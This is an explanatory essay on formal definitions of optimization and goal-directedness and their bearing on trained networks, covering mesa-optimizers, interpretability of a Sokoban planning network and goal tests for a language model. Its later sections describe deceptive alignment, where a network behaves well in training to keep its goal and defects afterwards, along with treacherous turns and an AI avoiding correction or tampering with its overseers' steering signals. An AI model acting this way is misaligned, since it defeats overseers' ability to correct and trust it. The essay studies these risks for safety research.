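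Flint counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. One commenter doubted the second claim, since a tree grows its branches towards light and drops its leaves with the seasons, which looks like responding to a model of its surroundings. The lack of a separate engine doesn't rule out that the tree as a whole is an agent.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan had argued that some definitions of optimization absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it confines the water molecules to a small share of the places they could be. In Flint's analysis, the basin and the target set are the same, since both consist of the arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, so nothing moves from a larger set to a smaller one. The cap doesn't bring back a molecule that someone takes out.

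One reader passed on comments from a colleague, who objected that Flint had simply chosen a basin equal to the target set. She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. If the basin includes arrangements with water anywhere in the room, this bottle qualifies as an optimizing system, because every molecule eventually wanders in. A bottle with an ordinary cap fails even with the larger basin. Flint's conclusion about ordinary caps therefore still holds, but only the example of the displaced molecule supports it. She suggested always starting with a basin larger than the target set and using the system's behaviour to determine whether it qualifies.

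Filan's other example was a person who works to make money and couldn't do so without a liver. When asked whether this makes the liver an optimizer of the person's bank balance, Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system and that the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Flint would therefore ask only whether the whole is an optimizing system and drop the question "is X an optimizer?", which need not have an answer.

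Filan replied that the question does have an answer. The liver optimizes some things, such as keeping conditions in the body stable, but it doesn't optimize its owner's income. Refusing to single out parts is also a practical problem, because people who build a machine want to know what that machine will do to its surroundings. A commenter proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for the task's targets. The robot in the valley passes this test, but so does the liver, since giving one to a person who lacks it restores a system that makes money. The commenter noticed the same problem with accounting software, which produces correct accounts when combined with an accountant, and suggested requiring that the system still work when the human behaves differently. That would exclude the liver, because a person who stops working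 makes no money even with a liver.

### Who chooses the targets?

Flint gives billiard balls as an example of a system that does not optimize. If someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, they stop in a different arrangement. But the balls always stop, so suppose the target set contains every arrangement in which no ball is moving. This set is tiny compared with all the possible combinations of positions and speeds, and the table reaches it from any start. Moving a ball changes only which of these arrangements the table reaches, and Flint allows the same kind of variation for the tree. Nothing in the definition captures the difference people readily see between "a full-grown tree", which seems like one kind of outcome, and "balls lying anywhere", which seems like no particular outcome.

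The satellite raises a similar problem. Flint first says that a satellite is not an optimizing system because, after a push, it stays in its new orbit. Later, the essay gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating loop of states that attracts nearby paths. The first statement is right for an idealized orbit, because neighbouring orbits never converge. The reader's colleague pointed out that a real satellite does have a target, scorched wreckage on the ground, because air resistance gradually brings it down. If thrusters hold it in orbit, the orbit becomes the target and air resistance becomes the perturbation.

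She also found three similar but not equivalent definitions in the essay. Two require a small target set, while the most formal requires only that the basin be larger than the target set. The difference matters for the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum entropy, a nearly uniform gas. Flint excludes the universe, or at most counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system, because almost all its possible configurations are already close to a uniform gas. Under the most formal definition it is an optimizing system, and she thought that a system which gets nearly everything into its target set ought to count as a strong one.

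The choice of configuration space can also distort the result. Another commenter considered a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The program brings 256 possible starting values to one target if the variable has 8 bits, and about 18 quintillion if it has 64, although the task is no harder.

Flint's definition lacks Yudkowsky's condition that a supposed goal must improve an observer's predictions. Adding that condition would exclude the billiard table, because anyone who knows about friction can already predict that the balls will stop. It would probably also exclude the ball in the valley, which Flint wanted to include.

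Perturbations are also hard to define. Switching off a powerful AI takes only a tiny physical change, so a commenter argued that we can't sensibly measure a perturbation's size without first knowing which part of the system does the optimizing. If that is right, measuring robustness requires the separation between engine and object that Flint tried to avoid.

### Attractors without learning

Each year, LessWrong users vote on the best posts of an earlier year. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, Flint's essay came tenth or eleventh, depending on whose votes are counted. Its only formal review was largely critical.

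The reviewer pointed out, as Flint had acknowledged, that the essay described what mathematicians call an attractor, a set of states towards which a system moves from many starting points, known as its basin. The reviewer added that the final condition, about perturbations, is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in the basin will by definition return to its targets. Flint was unsure whether mathematicians study attractors that involve only some of a system's dimensions, and the reviewer answered that they routinely do. The essay's value therefore had to come from its applications.

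The reviewer's main complaint there was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, so the reviewer summed up agency as optimization plus learning. If the definition doesn't require learning, the risks from optimizing systems include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, as well as runaway global warming and vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of a different physical state expands through space. These dangers have little in common with AI and call for different solutions. The reviewer also noted that Flint had placed optimizing systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents, but had given as the example a tree, which isn't an AI.

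Flint could reply that the configuration includes the environment, so a system that copes with many environments has a wider basin. The robot that can deal with unexpected barriers is already a partial example. But learning is then only one of many sources of robustness, and a bacterium that infects many kinds of host has a wide basin too. Flint had conceded much of this in the comments. When asked about a black hole that swallows a galaxy, Flint agreed that it qualifies and said that the definition was not yet a good account of agency.

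The reviewer's last objection was that a target set divides outcomes into good and bad, while agents usually prefer some outcomes to others by degrees. Another reader gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so never reaches a target. Flint had noted that a bank balance has no upper limit. But he was reluctant to replace the target set with a ranking, because for any system one can invent a ranking under which it moves toward higher-ranked states. The reader answered that the only ranking that fits a rock in an otherwise empty universe is one that treats all states as equal. Flint then accepted that a version with rankings might be possible, if someone found a way to give such cases a score of zero.

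A different objection concerns time. A program could find the square root of two by setting the slope 4x(x² − 2) to zero and solving by algebra. Manheim called this direct solution, and it involves no series of estimates that move towards a target. A commenter saw no reason why it shouldn't count as optimization, since time isn't part of the problem.

### Later versions

Several later proposals deal with these objections, though mostly not with the one about learning. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) replaces the target set with degrees of preference. Suppose that u(x) measures how good a configuration x is, and choose a code that describes better configurations in fewer bits:

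length of x in bits = constant − u(x)

Raising the average utility then means shortening the average description. If four configurations have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 1, a matching code has lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Describing the final configuration takes 2.25 bits on average if the system reaches all four equally often, and 1 bit if it always reaches the best one. The formula doesn't include time, so it also covers the program that solves the equation directly. It doesn't determine who chooses the goal, because every choice of u has a matching code.

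*Order-theoretic optimization* assumes only a ranking of states and an ordering of moments in time, which is less than the previous definition requires. A system optimizes when its state rises in the ranking as time passes. This covers the traveller who always wants to go faster, and it still covers the ball, although the ball has no preferences. Comparing how strongly two systems optimize requires more than a ranking, such as a probability for each state or a utility function.

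*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) addresses the vagueness of Flint's measures by applying robustness and retargetability to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a fixed rule. A configuration in the game is a list of cells, so one can count exactly how many cells a perturbation changes. As an example of robustness, a seven-cell pattern called an eater can destroy a small moving pattern that runs into it and then return to its original shape. An observer still has to choose which patterns count as targets.

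The most fundamental repair concerns entropy. A commenter had argued that no closed physical system can satisfy Flint's definition. If a mushroom grows from spores in a sealed box, its atoms and the heat it gives off can be arranged in far more ways than the soil and spores could at the start. Flint had anticipated part of this objection and suggested assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit. But a time limit can't be enough, because the laws of physics are reversible. As Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), this means two different exact states of a closed system never become the same state. The system therefore has as many possible final states as starting states, and it can't shrink a large basin into a smaller target set. One of Flint's three definitions avoids the problem because it requires only "some part of the universe"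 to reach the targets.

Daniel C describes three ways to make a part of the world more orderly without breaking this rule. A coin that may show heads or tails illustrates them:

- A machine can turn the coin to heads and release heat, so that the lost information ends up in the surroundings.
- It can look at the coin, record the result in a blank memory, and then turn the coin to heads. The coin is now predictable, but the memory is not.
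- If the memory already matches the coin, the machine can use it to turn the coin to heads without adding entropy anywhere. There were two possible joint states before, and there are still two.

The square-root program uses the first method, because the computer overwrites each old estimate and gives off heat. The special bottle cap would also need one of these methods, because a device that sorted molecules without increasing entropy elsewhere would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

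Daniel C also wants a measure of order that doesn't depend on an observer's beliefs, and uses the length of the shortest program that can describe a state. *Foundations of Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2025) proves a version of the second law for this measure. The measure still depends on how finely one divides the possible states and, usually only slightly, on the programming language. It also doesn't exclude the billiard table, because balls at rest have a shorter description than balls in motion, since all their speeds are zero, and friction carries the difference away as heat.

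## What the definitions say of trained neural networks

Engineers know how a thermostat works because they designed it, but they have to study a trained neural network to find out how it works. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argued that training might produce something like a very elaborate thermostat or plant, which pushes hard towards some outcome without comparing options. Such a network could be severely misaligned if its makers wanted a different outcome, but Demski thought it would not plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. He admitted that nobody understood trained optimizers well enough to be confident of this.

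Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the mesa-optimizer paper, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021). A network learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the end, and is then tested on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, find the end as its developers intended, or navigate expertly to the arrow. In the last case, it has kept its skill but is using it for the wrong goal.

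Hubinger and colleagues would call this network a mesa-optimizer only if it searches, for instance by trying out routes internally before it moves. Demski would call it a controller whether or not it searches, because every step counts. Flint would call the network and the maze together an optimizing system. But the training mazes don't determine the target, because the end of the maze and the arrow are in the same place. Powers's test could separate the two possible targets, but only if someone thinks of moving the arrow while the network is on its way and checking whether the route changes.

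### Searchers and controllers

In a 2020 follow-up, Demski used the name "mesa-searcher" for a trained network that searches internally and "mesa-controller" for one that reaches its goal by other means, such as a collection of simple rules. He gave reasons to worry about mesa-controllers too, although they had at first seemed less worrying to him because they don't use a model of the world to plan strategically.

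A network can store the results of a search without running one. In an exchange about the smallest circuit that can do a given task, Demski said that such a circuit might follow the same policy as a searching agent and be "exactly as concerning". A table of stored answers, like the one imagined for chess, is competitive with running the search only when the search takes exponentially long. Still, the possibility that a network could follow such a policy without searching weakens the reassurance of 2019. If a searching agent would wait for the right time to betray, a controller that copies its policy would do the same without planning anything. A missile-like network, which has a model and a goal but steers by formula, would also be hard to prevent. Demski pointed out that limiting the computing power available for search would not stop it.

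Demski was also reacting to a report that networks trained by reinforcement learning kept improving at new tasks after their weights, the parameters that training adjusts, had been frozen. Any further learning had to be in their activations, the temporary values a network computes as it runs. The networks seemed to contain a learning algorithm, which might adapt to new situations and produce clever, unforeseen behaviour. A critic replied that the tasks were bandit problems, where any good policy tries the levers and then sticks with the best one, and that this is no more mysterious than a Pong program that tracks the ball. Demski accepted that the report was only slight evidence.

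He used the weather to show how ordinary prediction gradually becomes learning. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a network can learn that as a fact. If longer wet spells make another wet day more likely, it will appear to get better at predicting rain as the spell goes on. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the network has to work out the current one from recent days, which requires something close to a general method of learning. The closer a network comes to having such a method, the less its training data constrain what it will do. Demski came to expect that trained networks would pursue unintended goals fairly often, but thought this might become visible while the systems were only moderately capable, leaving time for countermeasures.

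Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* gives another reason to expect controllers in particular to have the wrong goal. A system that doesn't search needs a goal that makes the problem easier. In the maze, a controller can sense the green arrow and move toward it, whereas the goal "reach the end" only restates the problem.

### Steered optimizers

Steven Byrnes, in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020), described a different way in which an AI might acquire its goals. He imagined a "steered optimizer" with two layers. Programmers write the inner layer themselves, and it learns, builds a model of the world and plans, so it does search. The outer layer monitors the inner layer and gives it new goals by sending rewards or other signals. A steered optimizer might have just one very long run, whereas ordinary training might run a network millions of times and adjust its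 algorithm along the way.

Byrnes thinks the human brain works like this, with older regions steering the neocortex. Someone who tries a new food and loves it acquires the goal of eating it again, and may plan a trip to a different shop to get it. Programmers can't simply write a goal such as making paperclips into the code of a system that has to build its concepts from experience, because the system has no concept of a paperclip when it starts.

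In Powers's hierarchy, too, one loop sets the reference for another, but a steered optimizer can foresee the signals and plan around them. People do this when they refuse a drug for fear of addiction, protecting their present goals from a signal that would change them. An AI might likewise avoid situations where its overseers would correct it. If it came to value the signals for their own sake, it would have a reason to tamper with them.

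One advantage Byrnes saw for inspection is that the inner layer starts in a simple state that its programmers understand. It becomes harder to read as its model of the world grows, though, and by default they won't know its goals at any given moment. A commenter suggested that a misaligned system would have reason to remove the steering quickly, and so might make a clumsy attempt while it was still weak. Byrnes hoped so but didn't want to depend on it, since the system might not understand the signals until it could outwit the people sending them.

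### Why Hubinger looks inside

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Hubinger why the definition should depend on internals, since training selects for behaviour and researchers know little about what happens inside networks. Hubinger answered that behaviour in training can't identify the goal. A network that heads for the end and one that heads for the arrow behave the same way in every training maze, so researchers can't use their scores to explain which one training will produce. That depends on the training method's inductive biases, its tendency to arrive at some kinds of network more readily than others, and these biases act on internals. Estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer therefore requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is. Hubinger expected training to favour search because it is a fairly simple procedure that generalizes well.

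Continuing to train the network after deployment doesn't remove the problem, because the network has to act in each new maze before anyone can correct it. AXRP also covers deceptive alignment, the case that worries Hubinger most. In this case, the network has the goal of reaching the arrow but detects that it is in training. It goes to the end of each maze so that training won't change its goal, then heads for arrows once training is no longer a threat to that goal.

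This is a good argument for looking at a network's internals, but a weaker one for defining optimizers by whether they search. A network that follows green things by a simple rule also fails in the larger mazes. One critic of the 2019 definition mentioned a small network that learned to go to the nearest key in a game with keys and chests, without doing any explicit search. The critic also doubted that humans would qualify as optimizers, because no part of the brain seems to encode an explicit objective. Search matters more for deceptive alignment, where the network has to work out what its overseers will do.

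### Plans inside a Sokoban network

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, there were no known examples of mesa-optimizers. The most detailed evidence since comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a planning routine. The network keeps a memory between moves and runs its three layers three times before each move.

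In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal state. They also found that the network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and that training had encouraged this pacing.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded the network's plans square by square with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way a box would next be pushed off it, if at all, and another predicted from which side the player would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes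 to targets. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when they proved impossible. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the network's plans became more accurate.

They then edited the plans and showed that these influence the network's behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route. Using the patterns the probes had learned, they marked the short route as "never" and the start of the long one with a direction. An edit succeeded if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. Edits to the player's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. Edits to a box's path succeeded less often, in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of cases in the three layers, compared with 32,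 31 and 4 per cent for random patterns.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm. The network stores its plan in path channels, each of which is a map of the board for one type of information. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will be pushed right. When the researchers stopped 59 path channels from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

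The planning works in stages:

- The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
- Learned weights extend these marks one square at a time, preferring straight lines to turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it.
- Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

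This is selection in Demski's sense, or very close to it. The network considers several routes and discards all but one without moving a box. Like the chess program, it is a controller with a selection process inside, but it grows competing fragments of routes in parallel instead of scoring whole continuations. It also only partly has the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. The strength of a route works somewhat like a score, but it doesn't account for length, even though training deducted 0.1 points of reward for each step. The network tends to choose short routes because they usually connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose a longer one.

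They conclude that mesa-optimizers exist, and that this one has learned a value that differs slightly and harmlessly from its training reward. That seems fair, but the edits did not test the network's retargetability. They changed its route or its next move, while its goal was still to put boxes on targets.

### A language model in a grid

Language models are much larger and serve many purposes, which makes their goals harder to find. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a grid shown to it in full as text. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floor to dense mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on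 the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference.

Keys sometimes distracted the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 76 per cent on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles the green arrow example, although the key only sometimes overrode the stated goal.

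They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it identified walls poorly. Of the moves that were mistaken on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model sometimes pursued the goal competently but represented the grid incorrectly. Overall, though, its moves matched the real grid better than the reconstruction. They matched the reconstruction better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing several positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

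Another probe, meant to read the model's upcoming moves, got the next move right 42 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It was better at reading the next five moves in a row before the reasoning, when it got all five right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The reasoning seems to make the next move clearer but the longer plan less clear.

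Attempts to change behaviour by editing these activations mostly failed. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read them, had no effect. Replacing them in all layers at once changed behaviour, but only when done in the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. So far, Arghal and colleagues have shown that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves in the way the probes suggest.

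### How to test for a goal

Performance alone is a poor measure of goal-directedness, because a system may fail from lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore estimates a model's abilities from subtasks and measures how fully it uses them in a larger task. A model that could take many measurements to get an accurate estimate, but stops after a few, shows less goal-directedness than its skill would allow. For the maze network, this method could distinguish a lack of navigation skill from a failure to use that skill fully. The method would not detect a deceptive network that uses all its skill to reach the end of every maze during training.

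In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such test can measure an objective property. Under one behavioural measure, a system has a goal to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it acts optimally for that goal. In one of their counterexamples, a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way it turns, so every move is optimal and a random walk looks like a determined effort to reach the cheese. Even in an ordinary maze, behaviour may not reveal whether the mouse wants cheese in general, that particular piece, or just something to eat. With two competing mice, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and calculating that move soon becomes intractable.

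Tests of internals are also difficult because two systems can pursue the same goal by completely different mechanisms. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse that only knows it is looking for something yellow is in fact looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier did no better than chance at identifying each network's task from its raw weights. This is a reason not to expect one probe to work on every network, but it doesn't undermine the Sokoban results, which came from the activations of a network in use and which the researchers checked by editing those activations.

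Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. That would show how the maze network behaves among other systems and whether it persists when obstructed. But this tests only behaviour, so a network that detected the simulation could behave well in it.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more optimistic about measurement. It proposes interventions on simple dynamical systems, organisms and AI to separate those that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize goal information. A thermostat stores its reference temperature in the dial, which can be changed, but a ball in a valley has no stored goal, so one could only change the valley. In the maze network, one would look for whatever encodes "the arrow", alter it to encode something else, and see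 whether the network went there instead. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence of a stored goal than a probe or a change of route. If the alteration had no effect, the goal might still be spread across many parts of the network.

### Goals as pictures of the world

These tests need some idea of what a stored goal would look like. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests that a stored goal resembles a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because it isn't clear what a world-model is.

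A utility function gives every possible state of the world a score, usually based on a few simple features. Ngo calls it global but shallow, whereas a goal-model is local but deep. For example, an architect working towards a vision of a cathedral knows how each part should fit with the others, but may not know how to score an entirely different cathedral, or whether a 60 per cent chance of one is better than a 40 per cent chance of another.

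This makes a goal-model much like a controller's reference, but with many parts instead of a single number. The agent therefore has to weigh one departure from the ideal against another, which a thermostat never has to do. For example, an architect with only enough money for either the tower or the windows has to decide which omission leaves the cathedral further from the ideal. Any rule that always settles such choices is a measure of distance, and reversing its sign gives a utility function. Ngo's proposal is therefore most distinctive when the agent has no such rule, or has one only for cathedrals close to the ideal.

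Ngo accepts that control works best near the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course, but a student who wants to become a chief executive must first select among plans. A commenter objected that the student's choice is still control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. A dancer who learns six dances and lets a coach choose the best would be closer to selection. Ngo also suggests that people choose plans that fit their picture of themselves, so the outermost loop may be control after all. They may also protect that picture by ignoring evidence against it, which would be control of perception in Powers's sense.

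Another commenter described the decision transformer, an existing system that works somewhat like this. It learns to predict what players do in recorded games. To make it play, users specify that the player will win and carry out the moves it predicts. It plays reasonably well without a utility function or search, though it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. The Sokoban network's path channels are partly similar, because the same values predict where the boxes will go and cause the network to push them there. But they represent the route, whereas a goal-model in Ngo's sense would represent the finished board.
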